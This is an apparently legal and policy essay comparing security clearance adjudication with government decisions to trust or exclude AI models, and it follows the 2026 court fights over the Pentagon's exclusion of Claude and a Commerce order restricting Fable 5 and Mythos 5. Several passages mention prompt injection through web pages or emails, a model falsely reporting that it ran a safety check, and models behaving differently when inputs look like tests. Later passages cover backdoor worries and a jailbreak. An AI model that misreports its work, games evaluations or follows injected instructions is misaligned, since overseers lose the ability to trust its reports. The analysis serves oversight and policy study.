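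Published decisions show that similar cases can end differently. In December 2006, in ISCR Case No. 05-11392, DOHA's Appeal Board ruled against a 57-year-old who had used marijuana two or three times a year from 1974 to 2002, at times while holding a clearance, and had stopped about four years before the hearing. Nine days later, in ISCR Case No. 04-09239, it overturned a judge's decision to deny a clearance to someone who had used drugs for more than 20 years, also partly while cleared, and had stopped about five years before the hearing. The Board thought the judge had given too little weight to the person's therapy and changed way of life. Therapy and an extra year may well justify the different result, but it would have been hard to predict from the first decision alone.

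Such pairs can't show how common inconsistency is, because anyone can pick them to make a point. In 1999 USA Today described 13 DOHA cases. In 12 of them, people with serious offenses or other misconduct in their past had received clearances. Crawford and colleagues then searched DOHA's database for cases with similar issues and found 456, and DOHA had refused the clearance in 86% of them. Differences between agencies are also hard to interpret. According to *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, a post on a job board's blog, seven agencies refused between 0.0% and 8.5% of applicants in fiscal 2015, but their applicants and jobs differed too.

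### Is there racial bias?

A system that relies on judgment may also treat some groups worse than others. The research organization RAND could not measure this because the government does not ask applicants for their race during the clearance process. RAND's *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process* instead described where bias could enter. Investigators may favor people like themselves or look for evidence that confirms a first impression. Debts, drug offenses and arrests also count against applicants, and these are not spread evenly across racial groups. A follow-up, *A Diverse and Trusted Workforce* (Beaghley, Paige and colleagues, 2023), recommended revising parts of the application form and the guidelines, especially the questions on crime and money, according to ClearanceJobs (2023).

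Clearance records lack data on race, so researchers at a Pentagon center matched them to personnel files that include it. Their study, *An Examination of Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Disparities* (Lo, Ciani and colleagues, 2023), covered 976,858 sailors, marines, civilians and contractors in the Department of the Navy from 2017 to 2019. Among those whose cases came up for a decision, 1.3% of Black personnel and 1.4% of white personnel received a statement of reasons. The researchers found no conclusive difference by race, ethnicity or sex in that outcome, or in final decisions, suspensions or security incident reports.

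This is good evidence against a large racial gap in the Navy's results, though errors in matching the records may have hidden real differences. The study also found almost no difference by age, or between service members and contractors. The similarity between service members and contractors is surprising because, in GAO's figures, military and civilian staff lost clearances mostly over crime and drugs, and contractors over money. Matching errors would make the groups look more alike than they are. Lo and colleagues recommended repeating the study across the whole Pentagon and checking whether some groups wait longer for a decision.

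### Does one agency accept another's decision?

Federal agencies must generally accept each other's clearance decisions, a rule called reciprocity, but an employee who moves between agencies may still have to go through vetting again. GAO surveyed 31 agencies, and respondents at 17 said they sometimes did not trust another agency's process, according to Federal Times (2024). In the same audit, GAO found that the two offices that oversee vetting lacked reliable data on how often agencies honored earlier decisions. In a later audit, GAO found that much of the government's clearance data for 2020–2024 understated how long the process took.

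This distrust partly follows from the other two problems. An agency that gives its own staff a full hearing has some reason to doubt a decision that another agency made from written records alone. More than 20 agencies have sent contractors' cases to DOHA, which shows that agencies can share a process.

### Why results vary, and whether they should

The guidelines leave a lot to the adjudicator's judgment. Adjudicators in the 2000 study wanted clearer definitions of "recent", "isolated" and "serious", terms that often determine whether old misconduct still counts. In a 2026 case about THC, the active ingredient in cannabis, a DOHA judge wrote that the guidelines are "not inflexible rules of law". One judge's decision doesn't bind another, so an applicant can't rely on an earlier lenient ruling about drug use.

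Secrecy makes inconsistent results harder to notice. DOHA publishes its decisions in contractors' cases, which allowed Miller (2018) to collect 20,514 of them for *Data Analysis of Security Clearance Appeal Decisions*. The service boards have decided cases in private, and a lawyer had to sue for the records. According to ClearanceJobs, even DOHA did not know what the boards did with its judges' recommendations.

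DOHA's Appeal Board reviews whether a judge's conclusion was reasonable, so it can uphold two judges who reached opposite conclusions on much the same facts. Crawford and colleagues found that the Board gave a clearance to two of the 133 people who appealed a refusal, and took one away in 21 of the 38 cases that the government appealed. This gap doesn't prove that the Board favored the government. Government lawyers appealed a smaller share of their losses and may have chosen the strongest cases, and the rule that doubts count against the applicant also helps them on appeal. Still, judges who lean toward refusal have had little reason to expect the Board to overturn their decisions.

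The usual defense of inconsistent adjudication is that judging individuals requires some variation. A rule that looked only at debt would treat a person who went bankrupt after cancer treatment the same as a person who gambled away the same sum. The government has also automated many of the easy cases. From 2009, software handled about 30% of Secret-level clearances at the Defense organizations that used it, according to PERSEREC's *Past Achievements*. It picked out files with nothing adverse in them, leaving human adjudicators the files on which reasonable people differ.

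This defense works when the facts differ. It doesn't explain why experienced adjudicators disagreed on identical files about a quarter of the time, although the researchers chose those files to be hard. The defense doesn't apply to procedure at all, because whether an employee may bring a lawyer or see the evidence has nothing to do with the employee's character. Those protections also matter more when a decision depends more on judgment.

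The services argue more narrowly that their own boards understand their missions and know what risks they can take. DOHA officials answered that reciprocity has undercut this argument. Once other agencies must accept an Air Force decision, the Air Force's particular needs are a poor basis for making it. The services' argument would be stronger if their boards, when they disagreed with a judge, granted clearances as readily as they refused them.

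### What carries over to AI models

Clearance adjudicators use past conduct to predict future conduct, and an official deciding whether to trust a model has to do the same. Several of the nine "whole person" factors apply to models with little change: how serious the failure was, the circumstances in which it happened, how often and how recently it happened, what has changed since, and how likely it is to recur. The factor about pressure and coercion has a rough counterpart, because an outsider can hide instructions in a web page or email and a model that reads them may carry them out. Age, voluntary participation and motive have no clear equivalent.

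Both people and AI models can have partial access. A person may have a Secret clearance but not a Top Secret one, and a model may have permission to read a database but not to change it. Officials can restrict a model's access more precisely than a person's. If an assistant sends confidential attachments to the wrong people, the deployer can remove its email tool the same day and leave everything else running. It's hard to restrict an engineer that narrowly when their whole job depends on one clearance. So an official who revokes all of a model's access should have to explain why a smaller restriction wouldn't be enough.

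Secret evidence is a problem in both settings, and agencies have an additional reason for secrecy with models. An agency may have learned of a weakness from an intelligence source, but it may also want to keep its test questions secret because a vendor that sees them could train the model to pass. DOHA gives the person as full a summary as security allows, and this practice could work for models too. A vendor needs to know what kind of task the model failed, how often, and with which tools, but it doesn't always need the exact questions.

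### What does not carry over

People who lose their clearances can lose their careers and be branded untrustworthy. Much of clearance procedure, especially the right to appear in person, reflects these risks. A model has no career, and there is no settled reason to think losing access injures its dignity. But its vendor has money and a reputation at stake, and deployers and their users may depend on the service. Those interests support accurate decisions and a real chance to reply, but they don't obviously call for a personal appearance. They also support protection against retaliation, since an official could exclude a model to punish its vendor, just as a president can revoke a lawyer's clearance to punish him for his clients.

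Clearance law also assumes that the person who reapplies is the same person who lost the clearance. But a vendor may replace a model every few months, and the new version can be better at one task and worse at another. Evidence about the old version is still relevant, because vendors often reuse data and training methods, but its weight depends on what changed. A one-year wait before reapplying gives a person time to show reform, but it makes little sense for a model that the vendor could fix in a week or leave unfixed for two years.

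Many copies of a model version can run at once, so one wrong decision can disable a tool in hundreds of offices or leave a dangerous one running in all of them. The copies also provide much more evidence than is available for a cleared engineer, since no two engineers are the same. A failure at one hospital is direct evidence about the identical version at another, provided the software around it is similar.

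The usual defense of inconsistent decisions is also weaker when the copies are identical. Two agencies may reasonably reach different decisions about the same model version if one uses it to summarize public comments and the other lets it change payroll records. If they use it for the same task, with the same tools and data, their decisions should match or one agency should explain the difference. Sharing test results would help, and it would be easier than persuading one agency to trust another's impression of a job applicant.

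The comparison fails most clearly on the subject's own testimony. The engineer can say why she answered "no" on the form, and the judge can watch her testify and decide whether to believe her. A model can explain its earlier output, but that explanation is more generated text and may not match what caused the output. Logs and repeated trials are better evidence. The people who can testify are the vendor's engineers and the deployer's staff, and each group may have reasons to blame the other.

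Clearance cases also have no party like the vendor, which has a commercial interest in the result, may hold most of the technical evidence, and can alter the model while the case is under way. Most people who contest the loss of a clearance have much less money and information than the government. A large vendor may know far more about its model than the agency does, so copying every protection for the individual could protect the party that needs it less.

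### Four guidelines, translated

The guideline on handling protected information fits AI models best. As Miller summarizes it, it covers deliberate or negligent failure to follow the rules for such information. A comparable failure would be a coding assistant that copies customer records into a public website while trying to fix a bug. Logs may record exactly what it sent and where. "Deliberate or negligent" is harder to apply because it describes a state of mind. For a model, it is more useful to ask which part of the system failed. The model may have ignored an instruction, or the deployer may have given it access to records it never needed. If the deployer was at fault, replacing the model would not fix the problem. Revocation can also be more complete for a model than for a person, because a deployer can delete a copy that it trained on secret files, while a dismissed engineer still remembers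 the secrets.

The guideline on personal conduct is mostly about honesty. A model can fail in a similar-looking way, for instance by reporting that it ran a safety check when the log shows it didn't. But a judge treats a deliberate lie as a sign of character and gives almost no weight to an honest mistake, so intent often decides the case. Models produce false statements for many reasons, and an official can learn very little from a single one. The official needs to know how often the model makes them, on what tasks, and whether anyone downstream would catch them. It makes more sense to ask about the vendor's intent. A vendor that reports a fault before its customers find it deserves the same credit as a person who promptly corrects a falsehood.

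When adjudicators assess foreign influence, they look for relatives, property or business abroad that a foreign government could use as leverage. A model has no family to threaten, so the equivalent concern is who controls it: who owns the vendor, where the servers are, who can send an update, and whether someone tampered with the training data. These questions are about a company and its supply chain, so the ownership review for a facility clearance is a closer match than the review of an individual. The remedies also differ. An agency can run a model on its own isolated computers, which stops the vendor from changing it but doesn't fix a flaw already in the weights.

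The guideline on financial considerations fits AI models worst, although it is the one cited most often against contractors. Of 486 contractors refused clearances in 2017, 378 had financial problems among the reasons, according to *Security Clearance Denial Rates*. A model has no debts and can't sell secrets to pay them, so simply replacing "person" with "model" in this guideline wouldn't make sense. A government could apply it to a vendor that is short of cash and may cut back on testing or close down, but ordinary supplier checks already cover whether a product will stay safe and supported.

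### Does *Egan*'s reason for deference apply?

The Supreme Court deferred to the Navy in *Egan* partly because a clearance decision is a prediction about a person, and nobody can test that prediction in advance. A judge can't replay the engineer's next five years many times and count how often she discloses a secret.

An evaluator can run one version of a model through the same task a thousand times, change a single condition, and run it again. An expert for the vendor can repeat the work on an identical copy. If an agency says that a version leaks personal data when users ask in Spanish, a reviewer can check whether it does, how often, and whether the vendor's fix stopped it. Courts and technical boards already handle questions of this kind about products, and little in *Egan*'s reasoning supports deferring to an agency's answers to them.

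Testing doesn't settle everything, however. A model may behave differently when its inputs look like a test, or when it has tools that the evaluator left out. Outside experts may be unable to recreate a classified system. Even perfect tests can't determine what level of risk is acceptable. One failure in 10,000 may be fine for sorting invoices but intolerable for choosing military targets. Security officials do know more than judges about how much damage a leak would do and what a foreign intelligence service is likely to try. A reviewer could examine the test results closely and still defer to those officials on these points.

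The government's best argument for broader deference is that it often has to predict the vendor's behavior as well as the model's. It may fear that a company will withdraw its model during a war or change it without warning. Testing cannot settle that, because it depends on what people at the company will decide, which brings the case closer to *Egan*. But *Egan* concerned an individual's access to classified information, which most government software never handles. Courts have already reached opposite results on the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, a dispute that began when the vendor and the military disagreed over how the military could use the model.

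## What process did Anthropic get when the Pentagon excluded Claude?

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic first and considered its objections afterward. A federal judge in California ruled in August 2026 that this was unlawful, but in September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The rulings concern separate orders under separate statutes, so both can be in force at once. But the judges also disagreed about what the Constitution requires.

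### From a contract dispute to an exclusion

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms always ruled out two military uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. With those limits in place, the Pentagon's security agency, DCSA, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the GSA authorized Claude at FedRAMP High, the top level of cloud security for unclassified data, and in July the Pentagon made an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin, who sits on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, listed these facts as undisputed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

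That fall the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon. He and Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months.

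On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new term. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the military, to get Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was directing the designation, that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and that the decision was final.

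The formal steps came afterward:

| Date (2026) | What happened | What Anthropic could do |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Hegseth announced the exclusion on social media | Nothing, because the announcement offered no way to respond |
| March 3 | Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes | Nothing, because it had not yet received them |
| March 4 | Anthropic received the notices, which took effect at once | Ask the Pentagon to reconsider, without having seen its evidence |
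| March 19 | The Pentagon sent its supporting material | Answer the Pentagon's reasons for the first time |
| June 3 | Hegseth refused to reconsider | Ask a court to review the refusal |

Anthropic went to court before the supporting material arrived. On March 9, it filed one case in California and another in the D.C. Circuit, Lawfare reported.

The material included Michael's four-page memorandum of March 2. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought the military had crossed its red lines. He called Anthropic "a hostile party" and warned of hidden biases and backdoors. He also cited the company's contract terms, its press statements, and an Anthropic executive's question about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press accounts tied that question to the January raid that captured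 Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the Pentagon before the exclusion that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Anthropic disputed the memorandum's central technical claim. It said that once a version of Claude is running on a classified system, the company cannot see the military's prompts, change the model or turn it off. A new version replaces the old one only after the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test it and the Pentagon approves it. In California the government offered no evidence against this account and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version.

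### Two statutes on "supply chain risk"

Hegseth based the exclusion on two statutes. Congress passed the first, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in the defense authorization act for 2011, out of concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code in military systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and any executive agency can use it.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
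|---|---|---|
| Definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the company | The statute requires none | Before the decision; in urgent cases, as soon as practicable afterward |
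| Time to respond | None in the statute, though the Pentagon's letter allowed 30 days to appeal | 30 days from the notice |
| Less intrusive measures | Officials must find in writing that none is reasonably available, and tell Congress which they considered | The same |
| Court review | A suit in federal district court, with a possible bar if officials limit disclosure | A petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |

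If the Pentagon limits what it discloses about a determination, § 3252 bars federal courts from reviewing an action "under such authority". Lawfare argued that this phrase may protect only the decision to withhold information, not the exclusion itself. The government filed its entire record on the California court's public docket, so secrecy was not an obstacle there.

The Pentagon had less intrusive options. It could have kept the version of Claude it had already tested and refused new ones, tested new versions more thoroughly, barred Claude from particular systems, or let its contracts run out. Lin found no discussion of any such measure in the government's record.

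### *Hesai* and the right to answer first

Just over five weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, a different panel of the same court decided a case about another Pentagon blacklist. In January 2024, the Pentagon put Hesai, a Chinese company that makes laser sensors for cars, on a public list of "Chinese military companies". After Hesai sued, the Pentagon withdrew that listing in October and immediately issued a new one with added reasons and evidence. The Pentagon did not show Hesai the unclassified evidence or let the company respond before the decision was final.

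In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) wrote for the court that this violated due process. He first had to decide whether Hesai had lost anything the Constitution protects, and he used the "stigma-plus" doctrine, which grew out of *Paul v. Davis*. Under that doctrine, a company must show damage to its reputation (the stigma) and either the loss of a legal right or a stigma so severe that it broadly shuts the company out of its trade (the plus).

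The classic case of the stigma-plus doctrine is *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), in which a police chief posted notices in liquor stores forbidding the sale of alcohol to a named woman. The notices shamed her and took away her right to buy alcohol. For Hesai, the stigma was the military label, and the plus was its automatic exclusion from some government contracts and aid. Hesai did not need to name a specific contract it wanted, because it had lost the right to be considered for them.

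The court then relied on its earlier national security cases to decide when Hesai should have been heard. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (*NCRI*, 2001), two organizations challenged their joint designation as a foreign terrorist organization. The court held that once the secretary of state reached a tentative decision, she had to notify them, show them the unclassified evidence and let them reply at least in writing. She could postpone these steps only by showing a "particularized need", meaning a concrete reason why warning these organizations would do harm.

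In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the court applied the same rule to a business. Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, had bought four American companies that were developing wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. President Obama ordered it to sell them. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented in Anthropic's case, wrote that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and rebut it before the president acted.

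In *Hesai* the Pentagon argued that a company with advance notice might hide its ties to a foreign government, such as by moving assets into new firms. The court accepted that such a danger could justify acting without notice. In a Supreme Court case about a yacht, for example, officials could seize the boat without warning because the owner might have sailed it away. But the Pentagon had not explained how notice would help Hesai hide its ties, since Hesai was publicly traded and already knew it was on the list.

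The Pentagon also argued harmless error, the rule that lets a court excuse a procedural mistake that did not affect the outcome. The court ruled for Hesai even though Hesai had not identified what extra evidence it would have offered. The court could not presume that a reply would have made no difference, especially because Hesai had never had a chance to answer the new evidence.

Hesai won only a chance to respond. As in *NCRI*, the court sent the case back for a proper procedure but left the designation in place in the meantime.

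### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin ruled on August 27, nine days after *Hesai*. Her case covered the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under § 3252. She decided nearly every claim for Anthropic without a trial because she found no material dispute about the facts.

Lin held that Anthropic did not fit § 3252's definition of a risk. She read "adversary", "sabotage" and "subvert" as referring to covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. The government replied that a company so hostile in public might turn to sabotage if it didn't get its way, and asked for the greatest deference to this prediction. Lin saw no evidence that public hostility would lead to sabotage, and thought there was no articulable basis to defer to. She reasoned that many software vendors could hide something in an update, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions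 and argued in public.

Lin applied the stigma-plus test and the *Mathews* factors to the due process claim. The government had labeled Anthropic an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work, which Anthropic expected to cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The risk of error was high because Michael's memorandum rested on a misunderstanding of the technology that Anthropic could easily have corrected. She also saw no urgency, because the Pentagon had tested the versions it was running and decided when to install new ones, so it had time to hear from Anthropic before acting.

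The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules. A regulation requires the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a § 3252 designation. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He explained that a 2025 reorganization had given his office responsibility for AI supply chain risks, but nobody had changed the regulation. Hegseth had written that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but he did not say which he had considered, and his six letters to congressional committees left out the discussion the statute requires. The government called these errors harmless. Lin answered, citing *Hesai*, that Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information.

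She also concluded that the stated reasons looked like a pretext. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, and Michael's memorandum was dated the following Monday. The government cited a Supreme Court case, *Biden v. Texas*, to point out that officials may start with a preference, but the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering. The Pentagon's account also changed. In a declaration on March 17, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about risks from new versions. On March 4, the day the notices arrived, he had emailed Amodei about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

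The government's later conduct added to her doubts. In April, agencies began working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. In May, government lawyers told the D.C. Circuit that the company might "pull the plug" on the military, according to the paraphrase in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). At the time, officials were working out how to adopt Mythos to counter cyber threats.

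Finally, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Hegseth's announcement condemned Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael wrote that the risk grew as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence, and that it would not have kept negotiating if speech were the problem. Lin inferred the opposite from the negotiations, reasoning that if officials were still willing to sign a contract, they wanted to punish the public criticism.

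The evidence on motive is less one-sided than Lin's opinion suggests. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal, and he tied it to the contract term, so a private refusal might have brought the same response. But Amodei had been writing and giving interviews about these limits since January, and Michael listed the publicity among his own reasons. Officials may have been angry about both the refusal and the publicity. In that case, the result depends on who has to prove what officials would have done without the publicity, and Lin put that burden on the government.

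The judge set aside the § 3252 designation and barred the agencies from carrying out the president's order. She reasoned that the milder remedy in *Hesai* was not enough because the Pentagon had misread the statute as well as skipped steps. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude by lawful means.

Lin held that eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had acted without legal authority when they ended their use of Claude outright. The same claim failed against five others because they had taken only interim steps and made no final decision. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, had suspended access "until further guidance is received". Those five still lost on due process and free speech. An agency that calls a shutdown temporary may therefore avoid one kind of court review, but not a constitutional claim.

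Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, had also filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. The objection has some merit for future versions of Claude, which only Anthropic trains, but much less for the versions already in use, because Anthropic's restrictions on those were contract terms it had no technical means to enforce.

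### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit reviewed the exclusion under § 4713. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all.

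Katsas wrote the September 25 opinion, and Rao joined it. According to a detailed account by Bot Mutiny, an AI news site, they read "manipulate" broadly. Under § 4713 the risk can come from "any person", and they held that the person needs no bad motive. They wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic answered that it has no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Lin had thought the concern about future versions too distant to be urgent, but it was now central to the case for exclusion.

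This reading covers much of ordinary AI development, because vendors routinely train models to refuse some requests, and any such refusal might "deny" a function that an agency wants. If motive is irrelevant, the definition does little to separate a saboteur from a cautious engineer, so the statute's other conditions have to distinguish them. One is the duty to consider less intrusive measures. The majority held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining each contractor's use of Claude. That reason is practical, but it would apply to almost any large procurement.

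Anthropic argued that the Pentagon had claimed urgency to avoid the advance notice that § 4713 normally requires. The majority held that any error was harmless because Anthropic had received the supporting material on March 19 and responded to it, and Hegseth had then declined to change his mind. Anthropic could not show that an earlier challenge would have helped, since it had "already mounted a failed challenge". The majority also rejected the constitutional claim, holding that the need to move quickly allowed the Pentagon to hear Anthropic after the exclusion.

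The majority also found no retaliation. It agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but concluded that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused an essential contract term. It had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in § 3252. The rulings therefore don't conflict over the two definitions, but they still conflict over motive, because both courts were judging the same officials and largely the same events.

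Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She therefore concluded that the statute does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes, and that Anthropic's conduct fell outside it. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Clearinghouse's summary of the case wrongly reports that she thought Anthropic did fall within the definition.

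Each reading has support in the text. In the majority's favor, Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older statute has "adversary", and the list of acts includes "extract data", which does not necessarily imply malice. But the list begins with sabotage and ends with "otherwise manipulate", and it would be odd for Congress to put a power over ordinary contract disputes in that last phrase. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, sides with Henderson on the law's purpose. He argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own statements describe different threats.

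### Can the September ruling be squared with *Hesai*?

One panel of the D.C. Circuit can't overrule another, so *Hesai* bound the judges in Anthropic's case. Anthropic sent them the decision the day after it came out, and the government replied a week later.

The best argument for consistency rests on differences in the facts and the statutes. *Hesai* allows officials to act first if they have a concrete reason, and the military was using Claude in its operations during a conflict. The Pentagon did not claim to depend on Hesai's sensors in that way. Congress also wrote an urgent procedure into § 4713, with notice to follow as soon as practicable, while the law behind the Chinese list has no such provision.

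*Hesai* is even easier to distinguish on harmless error. The court there had to guess what would have happened if the company had answered the evidence, whereas Anthropic did answer it and Hegseth still said no. Even if the majority had found a violation, the remedy used in *Hesai* would have left the designation in force and sent the case back for a hearing, which Anthropic had arguably already received.

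The case against skipping notice starts with how little the Pentagon wrote about urgency. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says that Hegseth invoked "an urgent national security interest" in a single sentence, with no supporting explanation. Under *NCRI* and *Hesai*, the Pentagon needed a specific reason why notice would do harm, and it is hard to think of one here. Hegseth had personally warned Amodei on February 24, so a written notice would have revealed no secret. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, and Michael was still negotiating after the exclusion took effect. If the danger lay in future versions, the Pentagon could have declined to install one while it waited 30 days for a reply.

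A later hearing is also a poor substitute for an earlier one. *NCRI* required notice while the decision was still tentative, when an official can change course without embarrassment. Anthropic had to persuade a man who had told the public that his decision was final. If his refusal proves that earlier notice would have been pointless, any agency can cure a missing hearing by holding one later and rejecting the arguments made there. Unlike Hesai, Anthropic had also identified a specific error. The government stopped defending the claim about remote access but kept the exclusion. That could mean that the risk from future versions was enough on its own, or that no answer would have mattered.

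On balance, the harmless-error ruling can be reconciled with *Hesai*, because Anthropic's written exchange with the Pentagon distinguishes its case. The ruling on urgency is much harder to reconcile. The military's need for reliable AI explains why it might want to replace Claude, but not why it couldn't first spend a few weeks hearing from Anthropic. Even if Anthropic won on urgency, it might stay excluded while the Pentagon repeated the procedure. Henderson's reading of "manipulate" would help the company more, because it would mean the Pentagon had no power under § 4713 to exclude Anthropic for this conduct.

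### Where the cases stand

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel to reconsider the case or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic argued that the majority's definition gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the lack of notice was not harmless. It also said that an American company had received "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations", and that the majority had overlooked the Pentagon's own words in finding no retaliation.

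On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December.

In the California case, the government appealed Lin's March 26 temporary injunction in April. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit decided its case. No appeal of her August ruling appears in public reports as of early December. The government normally has 60 days to appeal after the court enters judgment.

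For now, Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the president's order and the § 3252 designation, so civilian agencies can buy Claude again. The Pentagon's exclusion under § 4713 remains in force with no end date, although the statute requires the agency head to review it every year.

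## When may access be cut before anyone is heard?

In an emergency, American officials may usually act before hearing the affected party if they have solid evidence and hear that party soon afterward. The Commerce Department issued its June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within about a day of an outside warning, under a law that gives the vendor no right to a hearing.

### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

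Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source close to the company, that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that the government did not object.

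On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials after its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. The administration had the National Security Agency review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient, according to Digital Today.

The two sides describe Friday differently. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said Amodei refused to act and the government then reluctantly imposed controls. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving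 no further details. Both accounts could be largely true. Amodei argued on the calls that the jailbreak was narrow, so by then he knew roughly what worried the officials, but he could have known that without seeing their evidence.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after the 90 minutes had run out. The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, with civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick cited export control laws but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, and that the jailbreak amounted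 to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic shut off access for everyone because the order took effect at once and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a Canadian on a work visa in Seattle. Many people also use a model through another company's software, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that the controls could extend to that indirect use. Officials had been asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 altogether, so the order gave them what they wanted, whether or not they planned it.

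### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on Monday, June 15. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The permission covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Listing organizations avoided the nationality problem because Anthropic no longer had to identify each user. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

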